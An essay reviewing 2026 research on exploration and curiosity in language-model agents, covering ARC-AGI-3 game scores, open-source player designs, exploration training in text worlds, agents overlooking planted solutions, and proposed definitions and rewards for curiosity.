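While a language model is being trained, nobody knows whether a later user will want a recipe or help with a broken toaster, so the training does not depend on that user's goal. Language models are therefore evidence, on a much larger scale than curiosity-driven game-playing agents, that broad ability can develop before a specific goal is given.

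Language models are weaker evidence about exploration because they don't choose what they learn from. People wrote the text for their own purposes, and developers selected it. Someone who explains how to unblock a sink, for example, has usually had a blocked sink. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out that learning depends on both which data a learner collects and how it models them. They consider the problem of collecting data far less solved. A language model can skip the kitchen robot's main difficulty, since people have already opened the drawers and written down what was inside. Developers also train current models further on tasks with checkable answers, so we can't credit all of an agent's ability to predicting text. To test whether an agent can explore for itself, researchers have to put it in an environment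 that its training doesn't cover.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of video games made for this purpose. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes clicks on a square. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so they require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and things that act with a purpose. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games mostly work differently from the public ones.

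ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games have "no stated goals". The standard prompt includes "Your goal is to win", but the model has to discover what winning involves. This is like the case where the family has chosen the robot's job and kept it secret, except that the model gets clues, since each level ends when the model wins it and the first level is deliberately easy. The games are therefore a better test of working out a hidden goal than of learning without a goal.

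Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's reported human score of 100% means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and an agent can earn a small bonus for beating it. If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%. An agent that took 100 would score 1%, although the testers normally stop an agent at five times the human figure. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but pressing a key just to see what it does is counted.

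Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that completed the first three levels with twice as many actions as people would score 25% on each. If it then got stuck, its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% ÷ 15 = 10%.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what went wrong in 160 runs by two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%. The models often identified what an action did but not how the game worked. By the sixth step of one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. But it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy the picture in the corner. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5,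 for example, guessed that a game about combining keys might be *Breakout*. Its training on human writing led it to rank possible explanations in an order that was wrong for this game.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the mid-year figures, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures, and Faisal (2026) gives the December figures in *ARC Prize 2026*.

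| Date | Model | Standard test | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

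With its memory features and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

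The two columns of scores come from setups that differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard test, it keeps only the notes it decides to write. With the developer's features, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with these features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score in the standard test. Much of the remaining difficulty in the standard test was therefore in keeping track of discoveries rather than making them.

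Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but they can't show how much it has practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of lookalike tasks, and suggests that models had trained on the Foundation's two earlier tests, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used those tests' colour code although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Such practice would prepare a model for games like these, though not for any particular one. The games are also simpler than a kitchen, because their rules involve no chance and somebody has made sure that each has a solution.

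### What to press first

Teams building open-source players had to decide how their systems should act before they knew what counted as winning. ARC Prize describes the three leading entries as of June 2026, which all used fairly small language models.

The first, from Tufa Labs, turned the state of the game into Python variables. The model wrote and ran code, took an action, checked the result and tried again, so it could express a guess about the game as a program. The team found that the model performed worse with their handmade tools than when it improvised.

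The second entry, Reki, gave its model pictures of recent turns and prompted it to describe what had changed, state a plan and choose the next one to four actions. Its fixed rules for exploratory clicks gave priority to small shapes in rare colours that looked like buttons. If clicking one type of object never changed anything, the system stopped clicking on that type for the rest of the level.

Neither rule refers to the goal of any game. The first favours things that stand out, which is a little like seeking novelty. The second has an effect like empowerment because it directs the agent towards things it can influence. But Reki's designer also knew that games tend to have buttons. The third entry could generate several candidate actions, choose between them, and prefer reversible moves when the model was unsure, but its best run had these features turned off. These entries don't suggest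 that a language model needs elaborate built-in drives to get started, though ARC Prize's account doesn't isolate the effect of Reki's two rules.

Tufa Labs won the December competition with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal. The best-paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, whose method gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

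### Exploring before the task arrives

Players of these games try to win from the first move. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the robot's month without a task. They put language-model agents in three text-based worlds: a simulated house, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents had no task, only up to 100 steps to explore and gather useful information. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then read a written summary of each agent's findings before attempting tasks in the same world.

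To measure exploration, Ye and colleagues listed facts about each world that a competent explorer should discover, such as which places an agent can reach and what it can do with important objects. An agent's coverage is the share of these facts that it discovers.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's later success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
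| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Summaries from poor explorers were worse than no summary. Training on tasks made both small models explore less, which suggests that practising for particular goals can weaken the habit of exploring. It doesn't always do so, since its developer had presumably trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a great many tasks, and it still found nearly everything without any exploration training from the researchers.

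Ye and colleagues then trained the small models to explore. A model made several attempts from the same starting point, and training made the choices in its above-average attempts more likely. On exploration attempts the reward was coverage, and on task attempts it was success. The combined method used five task attempts for every exploration attempt. These are the average success rates for Qwen3-4B:

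| Training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training, which gave no reward for completing tasks, produced about half the improvement that task training did for one model and about a third for the other, Qwen2.5-7B. Training with the goal helped more, but combining the two methods worked best for both models. The combination also performed best when the researchers moved objects around the simulated house, changed what some actions required and added distractions.

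Exploration training may help partly by making the agent repeat itself less. When the task-only model failed, 63% of its actions were repeats, and it never recovered from an error. When the model trained on both tasks and exploration failed, 25% of its actions were repeats, and it recovered from about 20% of errors. This would explain why exploration training helped even when the agent went straight to the task.

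The exploration reward still depended on people's judgement about what belonged on the list. A list that left out the toolbox would not have taught an agent to look for it. Exploring first also gave the agent extra steps in the world, which added only 2.3 points for the model trained on both.

### Walking past the answer

An agent can also explore well but not use what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests. In two of them, which involve programming and computer administration, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, agents use commands to handle everyday chores such as email and calendars. The researchers added a command and stated on the help page that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

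| Test | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which they used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw the AppWorld command in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. The model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution because it suspected the command was a trap, which could have been a good reason to leave it alone. In most cases, the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the user's request or in the agent's first step of reasoning, so they were able to understand it.

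These agents overlooked information that would have let them achieve the goal they already had, whereas the thirsty rats that walked past food were looking for something else. A learner that knows its goal may still fail to recognise what serves it, particularly if the help comes in an unexpected form.

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of Terminal-Bench runs in which it used the solution from 11% to 37%, but on AppWorld the share stayed close to zero. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them better at programming tasks but less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the agents fell back on habits they had learned for the tool instead of examining their surroundings.

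Narrow training had a similar drawback. A model trained on AppWorld solved 44.2% of its tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a broader set of computer tasks. But the broader model was more likely to solve a task at least once in ten attempts (69.0% compared with 65.8%) and more likely to use the hidden solution. Three attempts to train agents to notice unexpected information had no effect.

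All these results come from three models that were less capable than the leading models at the end of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores changed a lot in nine months, so the size of the problem may have changed a good deal too.

### Varied guesses and informative actions

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* cites the ignored solutions to support a broader criticism that developers often describe a system as exploring when it produces varied outputs. They can get variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often. A model asked why a fridge rattles might then offer ten explanations instead of repeating one. But it doesn't choose them by how much it would learn from testing them, and listing them teaches it nothing new about the fridge.

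The paper proposes that people call a language-model agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the current episode.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, which is the text it can take into account at one time.

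*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* finds that a few existing systems meet all four basic conditions. One of them, WorldLLM, writes hypotheses about its surroundings in ordinary sentences, revises them based on what happens, and seeks out events that they predict badly. If nobody has told the agent what to investigate, it must also meet a fifth condition, which is to choose its own questions. None of the systems fully meets this condition, because people still decide what the hypotheses can be about or which data to study.

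Defenders of current agents can reply that a language model learns from its context. After reading the first 20 turns of a game, it can predict the next one better, although its weights haven't changed. The paper accepts that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but objects that such agents choose actions to complete the task, not to learn, and that they lose the improvement when the context runs out.

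The objection about memory looks less serious for the newest agents. In one test setup, ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing a small library of programs for a maze game with guards and patrols. One of the programs compared its predictions with what happened. Such programs and notes can outlast the observations that led to them. The third condition is harder to assess, because an agent trying to win has good reason to press an unfamiliar key and see what it does. Soares's distinction between the drive and the behaviour applies here, since an agent may investigate very well for the sake of its goal and still fail the paper's definition.

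The paper proposes a test that could help separate the two. Researchers would give an agent a choice between actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. They would then remove the internal signal that rewards learning, and the preference should disappear. This second step is practical only if they can find such a signal. For systems whose workings they can't inspect, the paper concludes that curiosity has not been demonstrated, not that it is absent.

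Another reply is that reinforcement learning does change a model's internal settings. The paper responds that these changes usually come between episodes, too late to help an agent revise its beliefs during one. But training between episodes can make an agent explore better in the next one, as it did for Ye and colleagues.

### Rewarding an observation for what it explains later

Elmoznino and colleagues tried to supply the third condition directly. They used a sequence model, which predicts what comes next in the same general way as a language model, to work out rewards for a separate policy that chooses what to observe. An observation earns reward if it makes later ones easier to predict:

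reward = sum over later observations of log₂( probability with this observation in the context ÷ probability with it masked )

Suppose the robot tastes one of the two unlabelled jars and later bakes with it. The taste raises the model's probability of a sweet cake from 1/2 to 1, so the reward for tasting is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the robot never used the jars again, the reward would be zero, however informative the taste was. The reward is therefore more accurate when the sequence is long.

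Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this reward approaches the true information gain in settings where each result depends on the action and the hidden rules but not on the current state, such as a series of separate experiments. They also proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can equal the information gain in every environment where chance partly determines the next state. Suppose the robot drops a spoon and it bounces somewhere at random. Seeing where the spoon lands makes its position a moment later much easier to predict, so the observation earns reward even if the robot already knows everything about how spoons fall.

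The experiments used only the easier settings. In the first task, a policy chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave much noisier readings than others. In the second, a policy guessed the code in the game *Mastermind*, and in the third, it discovered the rules for transforming stones with potions. A simple reward for surprise also did well in the last two tasks when there was no noise, but with noise it did worse than random choice in all three. The reward for explaining later observations still did well with noise. In the first task, a policy trained on that reward did as well as one trained directly on the final test score. Because that score measured how well the policy's data revealed the function, the result shows that the reward works as a substitute for measuring knowledge, not that it prepares a learner for an unrelated task.

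These sequence models were trained from scratch on artificial data. Elmoznino and colleagues caution that large general-purpose models often have poorly calibrated probabilities, which would make the rewards less reliable. Nobody has shown that the method would work for an agent exploring a kitchen, where almost everything depends on the current state.

### Choosing experiments for a stated objective

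An agent that knows what it has to find out can rank experiments by how much their results would help, as Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker does when it decides to study electromagnetism. A language model could do this from the start in a field its training text covers well. For example, a model asked why a fridge rattles might check whether it is level before taking the back off.

An agent with no stated question would first have to decide that the rattle was worth explaining. Most of the language models that chose their own goals in the potion-brewing game used their turns poorly, but that result doesn't show how much a stated objective would have helped them. To test this directly, researchers could give one model a fixed number of experiments in an unfamiliar field, reveal the objective at the start of half the runs and at the end of the other half, and compare how well the model answers in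 each case.
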